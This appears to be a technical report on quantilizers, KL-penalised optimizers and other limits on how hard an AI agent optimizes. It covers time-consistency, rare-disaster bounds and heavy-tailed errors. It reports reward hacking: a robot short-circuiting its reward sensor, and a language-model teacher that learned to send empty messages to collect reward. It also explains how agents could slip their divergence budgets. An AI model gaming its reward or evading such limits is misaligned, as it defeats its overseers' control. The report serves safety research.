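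Suppose option A yields 5 for certain, and option B yields 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. A median maximizer picks A, because the median of B is zero. If B's prize rises to 1,000, the median is still zero, so it still picks A. A quantilizer would now rank B first, because it compares averages. It takes its quantile over options drawn from a trusted source, whereas a quantile maximizer takes it over the possible results of each option. A quantile maximizer has no trusted source and doesn't need to randomize, so its rule gives no bound on hidden costs.

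The two rules do run into the same difficulty over time. Gilbert and Weng state that the quantile criterion is not dynamically consistent, while de Castro and Galvao (2018), in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, prove that their quantile preferences are. Both are right, because they apply the quantile to different things. Gilbert and Weng take one quantile of the final result. De Castro and Galvao define the value of a plan recursively:

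value today = utility today + β · Q_τ[value tomorrow],

where β is a discount factor and Q_τ is the τ-quantile. A quantile of quantiles is not generally the quantile of the whole, whereas an average of averages, properly weighted, is the average of the whole. The recursive rule is consistent because each day's value already includes the next day's judgement. De Castro, Galvao and Nunes (2024), in *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences*, extend the recursive model to problems where chance as well as choice determines the next state, such as a worker deciding whether to accept a job.

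In an example from Li and colleagues, a gambler wins or loses $50 and then chooses between a game for $20 and a game for $100. Suppose all the bets are even and the gambler wants the highest 0.4-quantile of the total. The best plan is to take the $20 game after a win, which guarantees a total of at least $30, and the $100 game after a loss, which gives a chance to finish ahead. The four equally likely totals are −$150, $30, $50 and $70, so the 0.4-quantile is $30.

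A gambler who reconsiders after losing the first game considers only the second. The 0.4-quantile is −$20 for the small bet and −$100 for the large one, so they take the small bet and are certain to finish behind. The possible totals over both games are then −$70, −$30, $30 and $70, with a 0.4-quantile of −$30. A gambler with recursive preferences makes the same choices but planned them from the start. They value the plan at −$70, the sum of a $50 loss and a $20 loss, although the 0.4-quantile of the total is −$30. Li and colleagues criticize nested measures for this lack of a clear relation between their value and the total reward.

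Li and colleagues also answer the objection that whole-horizon quantiles are inconsistent. In their method the quantile level changes with past results, so the agent becomes more aggressive or more conservative as the run proceeds. A test that holds the level fixed is therefore the wrong one. They prove a weaker form of consistency, in which if one process has a quantile at least as high as another's at every level at a later time, whatever has happened by then, it also does from the start. The formula for T_q gives whole-plan quantilizers the corresponding property. Environment X above does not meet the condition, because after either first move it beats Y at q = 0.5 but loses to it at q = 1.

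## Why KL penalties carry over from plans to steps

A KL-penalised optimizer limits itself with a price instead of a cut. It chooses the probabilities Q that maximize

E_Q[U] − β · KL(Q‖p),

where KL(Q‖p) is the KL divergence of its behaviour from the base distribution and β is the price of each unit of divergence. A large β keeps the agent close to imitation, and a small β makes it almost a maximizer.

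A whole-plan quantilizer needs a cutoff that changes from step to step to keep to its plan, while a KL-penalised optimizer uses the same β throughout. A designer can apply the KL penalty to complete plans or to single actions and get the same behaviour, but the penalty protects much less against rare disasters than quantilizing does.

### The chain rule

The density ratio of a sequence is the product of the density ratios of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum:

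log [Q(a₁, …, aₙ) / p(a₁, …, aₙ)] = Σ log [Q(aᵢ|hᵢ) / p(aᵢ|hᵢ)].

KL divergence is the average of the left side under the agent's own behaviour. To average a term on the right, first average over the action in a given situation hᵢ, which gives the divergence of that step, and then over the situations the agent reaches. The result is the chain rule:

KL(Q‖p) = Σ E_Q[KL of step i in situation hᵢ].

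The KL divergences of per-step quantilizers also add up across steps. If their cuts fall between actions, each step contributes log(1/q), for a total of n log(1/q) over n steps. Additivity alone therefore doesn't explain why penalties carry over from plans to steps while cuts do not. Penalties carry over because the best plan under a KL penalty consists of the best penalised choice at each step, with the same β throughout. Cuts do not because the best plan under a ceiling on the density ratio of complete plans generally doesn't consist of equal cuts at each step.

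### The best choice under a KL penalty

The optimum multiplies each option's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score:

Q*(a) = p(a) · exp(U(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p(a) · exp(U(a)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, give this formula with 1/β as a parameter that they call the inverse temperature. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it for language models with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives U(a) = β log[Q*(a)/p(a)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any rival Q,

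E_Q[U] − β · KL(Q‖p) = β log Z − β · KL(Q‖Q*).

The last divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals Q*. So Q* is the best choice, and its value after subtracting the penalty is β log Z.

For the broker's ten trades with β = 1, the KL-penalised optimizer takes trade J 63% of the time, trade I 23% and trade H 9%. It averages 9.42, with a divergence of 1.26 and a largest density ratio of 6.3. The 0.2-quantilizer averages 9.5, with a divergence of 1.61 and a largest ratio of 5. If β were lowered until the KL-penalised optimizer's divergence was also 1.61, it would average about 9.7. The KL-penalised optimizer has the highest average score possible for its divergence, and the quantilizer has the highest possible for its largest density ratio.

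The hundred-step example shows more clearly how penalties differ from cuts. Each payoff is normally distributed under the base distribution. The exponential factor shifts that distribution up by 1/β without changing its shape, which adds 1/(2β²) of divergence per step. The three agents below all have a total divergence of log 10, about 2.30.

| Agent | Rule at each step | Expected total | Largest density ratio of a plan |
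|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step quantilizer | same cut, q = 0.977 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Whole-plan quantilizer, q = 0.1 | cut depends on the total so far | 17.5 | 10 |
| KL-penalised optimizer | same penalty, β = 4.66 | 21.5 | unlimited |

The KL-penalised optimizer raises each payoff by 0.215 on average, whatever happened before. It can apply the same rule throughout and still achieve the highest expected payoff possible for its KL divergence. Its density ratio has no upper limit because it keeps growing with the payoff.

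### From the last step to the first

To act one step at a time, the agent needs a value for each situation. Let r(h, a) be the proxy utility it earns at once by taking action a in situation h. If there is no chance in the environment, the value V(h) of the situation follows from the values one step later:

V(h) = β log Σ p(a|h) · exp([r(h, a) + V(next)]/β).

The value is zero at the end of the run, and the agent works backwards from there. In situation h it takes action a with probability

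p(a|h) · exp([r(h, a) + V(next) − V(h)]/β).

Multiplying these probabilities along a complete plan gives the plan's base probability times exp([U − V(start)]/β), because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, and so cancels. This is the probability that the whole-plan optimum gives the plan. Ortega and Braun prove a more general version, in which the designer can set a different β in each situation.

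The four options with scores 0, 8, 5 and 6 gave different results when a quantilizer chose in two stages instead of one. With β = 2, an agent making a single KL-penalised choice picks 8 with probability 0.621, 6 with 0.229, 5 with 0.139 and 0 with 0.011, for an average score of 7.04. If the agent first chooses between {0, 8} and {5, 6}, the recursion gives these branches values of 6.65 and 5.56. The agent enters {0, 8} with probability 0.633 and then picks 8 with probability 0.982, so its overall probability of picking 8 is again 0.621. Grouping the options as {0, 5} and {6, 8} also gives the same four probabilities.

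This depends on forecasting the agent's second choice correctly. The recursion values each branch at the score the agent will earn later minus the penalty it will incur. If the agent instead valued the branches at 4 and 5.5, as if the base distribution would make the second choice, its average would fall to 6.34.

Replanning is just as harmless. After a history h, the whole-plan optimum chooses the remaining actions with probability proportional to

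p(rest|h) · exp(U(rest)/β).

Payoffs already earned multiply the weight of every continuation by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized. The original rule still applies with the original β, so an agent that recalculates partway through arrives at the plan it already had.

In Taylor's two games, a KL-penalised optimizer with β = 0.169 and the 0.125-quantilizer have the same average total, 1.667. The quantilizer's cutoff for the second number depends on the first, whereas the KL-penalised optimizer always draws its second number from the same distribution. The KL-penalised optimizer has a lower divergence (1.59 compared with 2.08) but a higher maximum density ratio (35 compared with 8). If pairs with both numbers above 0.875 have a hidden cost of 64, the expected cost is 17.5 for the KL-penalised optimizer and 8 for the quantilizer.

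### The penalty must leave luck alone

Applying the exponential factor to complete trajectories, including the outcomes of chance events, can lead the agent to take bad gambles. Suppose the base distribution chooses equally often between a safe option that scores 5 and a gamble that scores 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0. The gamble averages 1. With β = 1, the factor gives so much weight to trajectories in which the gamble scores 10 that the agent gambles 94% of the time. It then averages about 1.25, compared with 3 for the base distribution.

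This agent plans as if it could make the gamble succeed by paying a KL penalty. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the resulting taste for risk to this false assumption of control. An agent that could influence chance even slightly would sensibly remove the unlikely but terrible results of risky actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the same diagnosis. The remedy in both works is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and let the agent change only its own actions. The value of an action is then a plain average over the chance events that may follow it:

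W(h, a) = average of [r(h, a) + V(next)],

V(h) = β log Σ p(a|h) · exp(W(h, a)/β).

With this correction, the gamble is worth 1, and the agent takes it only 1.8% of the time. Ortega and Braun reach the same result by setting the inverse temperature to zero at chance events, which turns the exponential formula into an ordinary average.

Some models deliberately give the controller control over chance. In Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, the controller directly changes the probabilities of the next state and incurs the KL divergence as a cost, but it can't make an impossible transition possible. Substituting z = exp(V/β) makes the recursion linear, so it can be solved by repeated matrix multiplication. Todorov also uses such models to approximate ordinary decision problems. In a grid-world test, the approximate costs correlated closely with the true ones (R² = 0.986)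 but were lower, as expected, because the controller has extra freedom. When each action leads to a known next state, choosing an action is the same as choosing the next state, so the difficulty disappears.

The penalty must also leave out choices that the agent never gets to make. In the earlier coin-toss game, suppose a designer penalizes the divergence of the agent's whole policy, which names separate numbers for heads and tails. Each number affects the score only half the time, but the penalty counts the divergence for both in full. With β = 0.25, the agent plans to name numbers that average 0.66. If it recalculates after the toss, it has only one number left to choose, and the average rises to 0.77. The inconsistency disappears if the penalty weights the divergence at each choice by the probability of reaching that choice, as in the chain rule. Cohen and colleagues likewise count divergence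 only on actions, though they take the worst case over what the agent might observe.

### The theorem that singles out this family

Few other rules are this consistent. In 2009 the mathematicians Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer proved a theorem about rules that assign a value to an uncertain final result, both now and at later times. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, restate it and prove that two periods are enough, whereas the original used an infinite horizon. In terms of scores, the conditions are:

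- A result that is at least as high in every case never has a lower value.
- Adding an amount that is already known to the result adds the same amount to its value, and a certain zero has value zero.
- A prize with any positive probability, and nothing otherwise, has a value above zero.
- Today's value of the final result equals today's value of tomorrow's value.
- Today's value depends only on the probability distribution of the final result, and not on when the uncertainty resolves.
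- There are at least two periods, and new, continuously distributed randomness arrives in each.

Any such rule must then have the form

value of X = (1/γ) · log E[exp(γX)],

with a single constant γ at all times. The family includes two limiting cases, the plain average (γ = 0) and the highest possible result (γ = ∞). It also includes negative values of γ, which give values below the average.

If X is the proxy utility of a plan drawn from the base distribution and γ = 1/β, this is β log Z, the value of the KL-penalised optimum. The plain average corresponds to an imitator, and the highest possible result corresponds to a maximizer over every plan the base distribution could produce. The published theorem is about financial risk, so its application to agents is this report's derivation. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover an agent with finitely many options, because it requires continuous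 randomness.

The value of a whole-plan quantilizer depends only on the distribution of scores, but no rule for later valuations makes it time-consistent. A per-step quantilizer that accounts for its own later cuts is time-consistent, but its value depends on how the choice is split into stages, as in the example with four options.

Beiglböck and colleagues regard the fifth condition as very demanding and replace it with a weaker one that lets the value depend on when information arrives. Many more rules then qualify, including conditional value at risk applied afresh at each step. KL penalties are therefore not the only consistent limits on optimization, but unlike the others, they do not depend on how a designer divides the decision.

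Engineers can build step-by-step rules from other penalties too. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* extends Todorov's method to the other Rényi divergences and obtains risk-sensitive agents. But those divergences do not generally obey the chain rule, so penalizing each step is no longer equivalent to penalizing the whole plan.

### A fixed penalty and a fixed budget

A designer might prefer a KL budget, which limits total divergence, to a KL penalty. The two are interchangeable in a single calculation, because for a typical budget some value of β makes the agent's divergence exactly equal to the limit. They are no longer interchangeable when the agent recalculates.

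In the hundred-step example, a budget of log 10 allows an expected total of 21.5. After 50 steps the agent has used half the budget. If it then plans the remaining steps with a new budget of log 10, it raises each remaining payoff by 0.303 instead of 0.215, and its total divergence reaches 3.45. If it renews the budget before every step, its expected total is 39.9 with a divergence of 11.9, more than five times the original limit. An agent that planned from the start to use a divergence of 11.9 would have an expected total of 48.9, so renewal breaks the limit and also wastes much of the extra divergence.

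Hansen and Sargent's *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?* (2001) analyses the same distinction in economics. Their decision-maker distrusts a model and imagines an opponent who distorts the model's probabilities, subject to either a KL penalty or a KL budget. With a fixed penalty, the decision-maker's preferences are automatically consistent. With a budget, they are consistent if the decision-maker tracks the remaining budget as part of the state. The opponent minimizes, whereas a soft optimizer maximizes, but KL is counted across steps in the same way.

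The agent has to decide in advance how much of the budget to leave for each possible future, and it must not revise that decision later. Hansen and Sargent explain why. The chain rule weights divergence in a later situation by the probability of reaching that situation, so a plan that almost never reaches it can diverge there almost without limit. If the agent could revise its decision once it was in that situation, it could adopt such a plan and do whatever it liked.

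Giving each step its own fixed budget also avoids the inconsistency. This works well when all steps are alike, as in the hundred-step example, but it wastes divergence on steps with little to gain.

A fixed penalty, however, doesn't limit the total divergence. With β = 4.66, a run of 10,000 steps has a divergence of 230 instead of 2.30. Doubling every payoff also quadruples the divergence. To hold the total at log 10, a designer would have to raise β in proportion to the payoffs and the square root of the number of steps. Cohen and colleagues met a similar problem when they trained a language model with a constant penalty per token. Once the model found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the model from learning at all. They switched to a fixed budget for the whole episode.

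The safest way to stay consistent is to choose the total budget first, calculate the β that uses all of it, and keep that β for the whole run. This works only as well as the agent can forecast the payoffs.

### Rare disasters

The broker's ruinous trade showed that a small KL divergence can hide a very large density ratio. A KL budget is therefore a weak guard against rare events. Suppose a disaster has a base probability of one in a million. If an agent raises this probability to x and leaves everything else in proportion, its divergence is

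x · log(x/0.000001) + (1 − x) · log((1 − x)/0.999999).

A KL budget of log 10 allows the probability of disaster, x, to reach about 0.20. A 0.1-quantilizer stays within the same budget but can raise that probability to at most 0.00001. The KL budget alone therefore allows a probability about 20,000 times as high.

Making the disaster rarer under the base distribution helps surprisingly little. For a base probability ε and a budget B, the formula implies

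x ≤ (B + log 2) / log(1/ε).

The limit on the disaster's probability falls only logarithmically as its base probability ε shrinks. If ε is one in a trillion instead of one in a million, a budget of log 10 still allows the agent to cause the disaster about 9.5% of the time. Cohen and colleagues write that a KL limit keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy, but this is true only when the budget is small compared with log(1/ε). With a budget of 10 nats (divergence measured in natural logarithms), an event with a base probability of one in a million can become more likely than not.

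An agent has a reason to spend its budget this way only if the proxy utility rewards the disaster enough. To raise its probability from one in a million to 0.20, a KL-penalised optimizer needs the disaster to score about 12.4β more than the alternatives. A bounded score can rule this out, since no option's density ratio exceeds

exp([highest U − average U under p]/β).

If a plan can score at most 5β above the base average, the multiplier is at most about 148. But when the score is a total over many steps, the gap between the best and the average plan usually grows with the length of the run, and this bound grows exponentially with the gap.

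### Errors with heavy tails

If the score has no upper limit, a small KL divergence from the base distribution limits the average score only if extreme scores become rare quickly enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as a proxy utility, which is the sum of the true utility and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential function of t. The paper proves that if the proxy utility is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, an agent can achieve any average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

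The agent picks a very high score t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, which adds about c to the average. The divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(1/p(U > t)), which for a heavy tail goes to zero as t grows. Suppose the base probability of exceeding t is 1/t³. Raising the probability of a score above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁴ adds at least 100 to the average, but the divergence is only about 0.003. A 0.1-quantilizer could raise this probability to at most 10⁻¹⁷.

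For such scores the sum Z is infinite for every β, so the KL-penalised objective has no maximum. If the heavy tail comes from the error and the true utility is light-tailed, the agent's proxy utility grows without limit while its true utility stays close to the base distribution's average. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although in their theorem the agent only fails to improve on the base distribution. A hidden cost with a heavy tail could make the result much worse.

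When the error and the true utility both have light tails, however, the average true utility grows without limit as β falls to zero, provided the two are independent and true utility has no upper limit. This can fail without independence. Suppose true utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy makes errors only on options whose true utility lies between −1 and 1, with mean zero and variance 4. Nearly all the highest scores then come from these mediocre options, so strong selection can't push the average true utility much above 1.

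Making a quantile cut ever stricter also stops helping when the error's tail is heavy enough. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent and have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true utility, the gain in true utility approaches zero as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a fixed q still has its cost bound.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for sequences that the larger model would overrate. A policy that produced the best one they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is evidence that a policy can't exploit those models to get a high average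 reward at a small KL divergence, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

One remedy is to cap the score or give it a lighter tail. This suits video games better than stock trading, because financial returns are heavy-tailed. A trading agent with capped rewards would have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

### When the base distribution is a learned imitator

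The chain rule limits an agent's total divergence but lets the agent choose when to diverge. Cohen and colleagues show how an agent can use this freedom when its base distribution is a model trained to predict people. The agent diverges from the model once to enter an unusual pattern of behaviour, and the model then predicts that the pattern will continue. The agent can then follow the pattern with almost no further divergence.

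Their main theorem makes this precise for an idealized predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data. Once something unprecedented has happened, some policy achieves almost the highest possible utility while keeping its divergence from the predictor below a bound. The bound depends on the lengths of the shortest programs that describe the utility function, the unprecedented event and the target level of utility. It doesn't depend on how long the agent acts or on whether the people in the training data would ever behave this way. More training data helps only by making the simplest unprecedented event more complex, which happens extremely slowly.

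In their experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral, a predictive model, served as the base distribution and also wrote the student's lines. Each conversation had 256 tokens, and the teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so the teacher learned to send empty messages that drew empty replies. It used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. A language-model judge preferred the base model's conversations to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

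A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a pattern that the base distribution produces about once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so the agent was probably further from real people than from the model of people. Such a gap can arise when the model gives a tiny probability to an action that a person never takes. The person's divergence from the model is then tiny, but an agent that copies the model exactly has infinite divergence from the person, despite having zero divergence from the model.

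Longer conversations with the same total budget did not make the teacher behave more normally. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher was silent about as often as in shorter conversations, and with 20 nats it was silent more often, although the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence of a run instead of the divergence per token.

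## Ways to act step by step and keep the whole-plan bound

A KL penalty is the same whether it is applied to whole plans or to steps, but it allows rare disasters that a quantile cut would prevent. A designer who wants the stronger 1/q bound over a whole run has to enforce it some other way. The table compares five methods for an agent with cut q.

| Method | Worst-case cost multiplier for the run | What it needs | Main weakness |
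|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one policy and follow it | 1/q | a base distribution over policies | may gain little when chance matters |
| Track the density ratio used so far | 1/q | exact probabilities at every step | heavy computation |
| Reject low-scoring sequences | 1/q, if actions don't respond to chance | about 1/q simulated runs | favours lucky runs |
| Cut each of L manoeuvres | (1/q)^L | a fresh evaluation after each manoeuvre | the multiplier grows with L |
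| Hand down target values | no general bound | a model of the environment | unknown costs |

### Drawing one policy and keeping to it

The most direct method is to draw a complete policy from the top fraction q at the start and follow it to the end. Taylor's proof then covers the whole run, as long as the agent never recalculates. A program can't store its response to every possible situation, but it can store the random seed it uses to generate them. It has to reuse that seed after a restart, because a new seed would start a different policy and the bound would no longer cover the whole run.

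The base distribution is harder to supply. Records of a trusted source show how it responded to the situations that arose, but not how it would have responded to others. Suppose the agent sees the roll of a hundred-sided die, then names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that amount. The source's numbers are uniformly distributed whatever the roll. If a designer assumes that the source's responses to the hundred rolls are independent, the expected scores of different policies are nearly equal, and the top tenth of policies average 0.551. If the designer assumes that the source settles on one number before the roll, the top tenth average 0.95. Both assumptions fit the records, and both agents keep the bound of 10.

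### Many policies that exploit the same error

A top fraction of policies can also be less varied than it looks. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states, which they call corrupt. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. They object that if there are many ways to reach a corrupt state, many different policies will get their high reward from it, so sampling among them gives little protection.

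Suppose the robot has 1,000 equally likely policies. Ninety-nine take different routes to the shower, one earns a high reward by cleaning, and the other 900 earn little. A 0.1-quantilizer goes to the shower 99% of the time. This is within the 1/q bound, because it is ten times the 9.9% probability under the base distribution. The problem is the base distribution, and one drawn from human behaviour might give the shower much less probability.

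Everitt and colleagues repair the method without using a trusted source. In the simplest case, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent picks a state at random from the M states whose observed reward is at least δ, and stays in it. If b states are corrupt, the chance of picking one is at most b/M. The agent's regret, meaning the true reward per step that it loses compared with a fully informed agent, is therefore at most

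1 − δ · (1 − b/M).

A higher threshold δ secures more reward from honest states but leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. To find the best threshold, Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are common, with at most a fraction δ of states below any reward level δ. If there are N states in total, M is then at least (1 − δ)N, and the best choice is δ = 1 − √(b/N), which gives

regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(b/N))².

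If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is 0.968 and the regret is at most about 0.06. Roughly half of that bound comes from accepting rewards below 1, and the rest comes from the risk of picking a corrupt state. Under the same assumptions, agents that maximize reward can have regret close to 1.

Most tasks require an agent to move around, so the general version samples policies according to the states that support them. A state's contribution to a policy is the share of time the policy spends in that state multiplied by the observed reward. A set of states supports a policy at level δ if each state contributes at least δ divided by the size of the set. The agent picks the collection of policies that covers the most states without any overlap between their supporting sets. It then draws one of the covered states at random and follows the policy that state supports.

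The 99 shower policies now share a single state. If the cleaning policy gets its reward equally from nine rooms, the robot cleans 90% of the time. The regret bound has the same form, with M as the number of covered states, but it is often weak because time spent travelling between rewarding states lowers δ. Everitt and colleagues also say that the general agent is impractical because it must estimate the value of every stationary policy.

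Randomizing each step does far worse in another of their examples. One action leads to an honest state with a reward slightly below 1, and all the others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Two standard rules for random exploration both favour the corrupt state. Softmax gives more probability to actions with higher estimated values, while ε-greedy usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. With 100 actions, even a uniformly random choice leads to the corrupt state 99% of the time, so the regret of both rules is close to 1. An agent that samples states instead of actions picks each of the two half the time, so its regret is about one half. This is another case where the result depends on how the designer groups the options.

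Everitt and colleagues also tested the simple agent on a grid of 25 tiles, one of them corrupt. With four honest goal tiles worth 0.9 each, it averaged a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold. Picking evenly among the five high-reward tiles would give 0.72. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, settled on the corrupt tile and averaged about 0.01. With only one goal tile, picking evenly between the two high-reward tiles would give 0.45, but the quantilising agent averaged 0.05 to 0.38.

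### Tracking the density ratio

An agent can also choose its actions one at a time if it records how far it has already departed from the base distribution. Let y be the cut that remains for the rest of the run. The procedure is:

1. Set y = q at the start.
2. In each situation h, choose a density ratio r(a) for every available action. No ratio may exceed 1/y, and their average under the base distribution must be 1.
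3. Take action a with probability p(a|h) · r(a).
4. Replace y with y · r(a). Leave y unchanged when a chance event occurs.

Since no ratio exceeds 1/y, the updated y never exceeds 1. At the end of the run, y equals q times the product of all the ratios, so that product is at most 1/q. This proves the bound for any choice of ratios that obeys step 2.

To choose the best ratios, the agent works backwards. Let V(h, y) be the highest expected proxy utility it can still earn from situation h with remaining cut y. Then

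V(h, y) = max Σ p(a|h) · r(a) · W(h, a, y · r(a)),

where the maximum is over the permitted ratios. W(h, a, y′) is the average, over the chance events that may follow a, of the immediate payoff plus V(next, y′).

With q = 0.5, this procedure solves the problem with four options scoring 0, 8, 5 and 6. If the agent first chooses between {0, 8} and {5, 6}, its best plan is to enter each branch with probability one half. This leaves y at 0.5, so the agent can take the better option in either branch. If the branches are {0, 5} and {6, 8}, the agent always enters {6, 8}. This raises y to 1, so it has to imitate the base distribution from then on. In both cases it ends with 6 or 8 equally often, as it would with a single cut.

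The recursion adapts published work on CVaR. In *Time Consistent Decisions and Temporal Decomposition of Coherent Risk Functionals*, Pflug and Pichler (2015) proved the decomposition behind the earlier formula for T_q, in which the cut moves from step to step. They use two gambles, each with four equally likely results, to illustrate why the cut must move. The results can be read as scores for a quantilizer with q = 2/3.

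| Gamble | Results after up | Results after down | Average of the top 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52, 28 | 60, 0 | 49 |
| Second | 59, 11 | 59, 7 | 47 |

The first gamble is better at the start. If the agent applies the same cut of 2/3 again after the first move, the second gamble looks better, by 47 to 46 after an up move and 46 to 45 after a down move. With the correct cuts, 5/6 after an up move and 1/2 after a down move, the first gamble remains better, by 42.4 to 39.8 after up and 60 to 59 after down. Pflug and Pichler stress that the right adjustment depends on the problem, so a designer can't fix the later cuts in advance.

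In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) describe the same limit as a budget for an adversary who changes the probabilities of chance events. The product of the changes along a trajectory must stay within the budget, so the adversary can't make the worst change at every step. Their algorithm treats the remaining budget as part of the state and interpolates between a finite number of budget levels. They used it to plan paths on a grid with thousands of states.

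Step 4 leaves y unchanged after a chance event because the agent can't change the probabilities of such events. In the earlier coin-toss game, the agent therefore keeps its full factor of 8 after the toss and scores as well as an agent that reconsiders.

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* proves with a small example that Chow and colleagues' recursive method can fail when it is used to choose a policy. A fair draw puts the agent in one of two situations. In one it receives 10, and in the other it can accept 0 or take a gamble that wins 100 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 50. The goal is to maximize the average over the worst half of results. That average is 0 if the agent accepts 0 and −14 if it gambles, but the method gives 4.

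A quantilizer avoids this error because it has no adversary. The same paper proves that a decomposition of value at risk, a quantile rather than a tail average, works because it also involves two maximizations. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* shows a further limit for CVaR by giving an environment in which no single policy that depends on the running level is best for every starting level. It recommends training separate policies for particular risk levels. This limit does not apply to the recursion above, where one table of V(h, y) gives the best ratios for every starting cut.

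To keep and use the record, the agent needs the exact base probability of each action, a value for every remaining cut, and a memory that survives restarts. Resetting y to q partway through would give the agent a second budget. In an environment without chance, it can instead keep a fixed threshold, as described earlier, and remember its total payoff. But totals may have no upper limit, while y always lies between 0 and 1, so y is easier to approximate with a finite table.

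Tracking y also lets a designer keep the agent from optimizing very hard after a poor start, by adding a rule that resets y to q whenever it would fall below q. No continuation can then have a density ratio above 1/q, and the bound on the whole run still holds because raising y only makes later cuts milder. In Taylor's two games with q = 0.125, the rule lowers the best average total only slightly, from 1.6667 to 1.6660.

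### Rejecting low-scoring sequences

The simplest method to program draws complete action sequences from the base distribution and carries out the first one that scores above the cut. In a deterministic environment, this is exactly a whole-plan quantilizer. It takes 1/q draws on average, or ten for q = 0.1, and needs more than 50 only about once in 200 runs. For a task of 100 steps, ten sequences contain a thousand actions, the same number an agent draws when it picks the best of ten at every step.

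The designer first has to estimate where the cut falls. With 1,000 trial sequences and a target of q = 0.1, the true fraction above the estimated cut is usually between 0.08 and 0.12. The agent must also be able to discard a sequence before it has any effect. This is easy for drafts of a text, but a trading agent needs a simulator because it can't take back real trades.

The method works badly when outcomes depend on chance, because a simulated run may score well through luck. In the earlier choice between a certain 5 and a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten, the top 5% of runs are exactly the winning gambles. With q = 0.05, the agent therefore always gambles and averages 1, which is worse than the base distribution's average of 3, although the 1/q bound still holds.

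The bound can also fail when actions respond to chance events. The agent may have chosen a sequence that responds to a price rise when the price has in fact fallen, so it has to draw again from its actual position. Suppose a coin toss adds 0.1 to the score on heads, after which the agent names a number between 0 and 1. With q = 0.125, the cutoff for the total score is 0.925. After heads, the agent accepts numbers from 0.825 upwards, which is the top 17.5%. After tails, it needs a higher number to reach the same cutoff, so it accepts only the top 7.5%, and its density ratio is 13.3 instead of the permitted 8.

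A designer can remove the effect of luck by drawing complete policies, estimating each one's average score over many simulated runs, and rejecting policies instead of runs. This restores the bound but requires many more simulations and, again, a base distribution over policies.

### Cutting one manoeuvre at a time

As a compromise, Kosoy has suggested applying the cut to a manoeuvre, a limited series of steps. The base distribution is the user's own policy, and the score is the probability of eventual success that the user would estimate at the end of the manoeuvre. If the user's own behaviour would corrupt that estimate with probability ε, the quantilizer corrupts it with probability at most ε/q. Kosoy uses quantilization here only to prove that a suitable policy exists. The proposed AI would maximize expected utility under a separate safety constraint.

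Longer manoeuvres reduce the number of cuts. In the earlier example with 100 normally distributed payoffs, the length of a manoeuvre has the following effect.

| Steps per manoeuvre | Expected total with q = 0.1 each time | Multiplier for the run | Expected total if the run's multiplier is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175.5 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 5.5 |
| 10 | 55.5 | 10¹⁰ | 11.3 |
| 25 | 35.1 | 10⁴ | 14.0 |
| 100 | 17.5 | 10 | 17.5 |

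If each manoeuvre uses q = 0.1, even ten manoeuvres of ten steps have a multiplier of ten billion. Manoeuvres are therefore safe only if harm does not build up from one to the next. If the user would cause a disaster with probability at most ε during any manoeuvre, whatever situation the manoeuvre starts from, the risk over L manoeuvres is at most Lε/q. With ε at one in 100,000 and q = 0.01, the risk over a hundred manoeuvres is at most 10%.

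This assumption is hard to meet mainly because it must hold in situations the agent has created. Having the user evaluate the results after each manoeuvre can help, since the user may notice a dangerous trend and change the scores. An agent that relies on its own fixed proxy doesn't get this correction.

### Handing down target values

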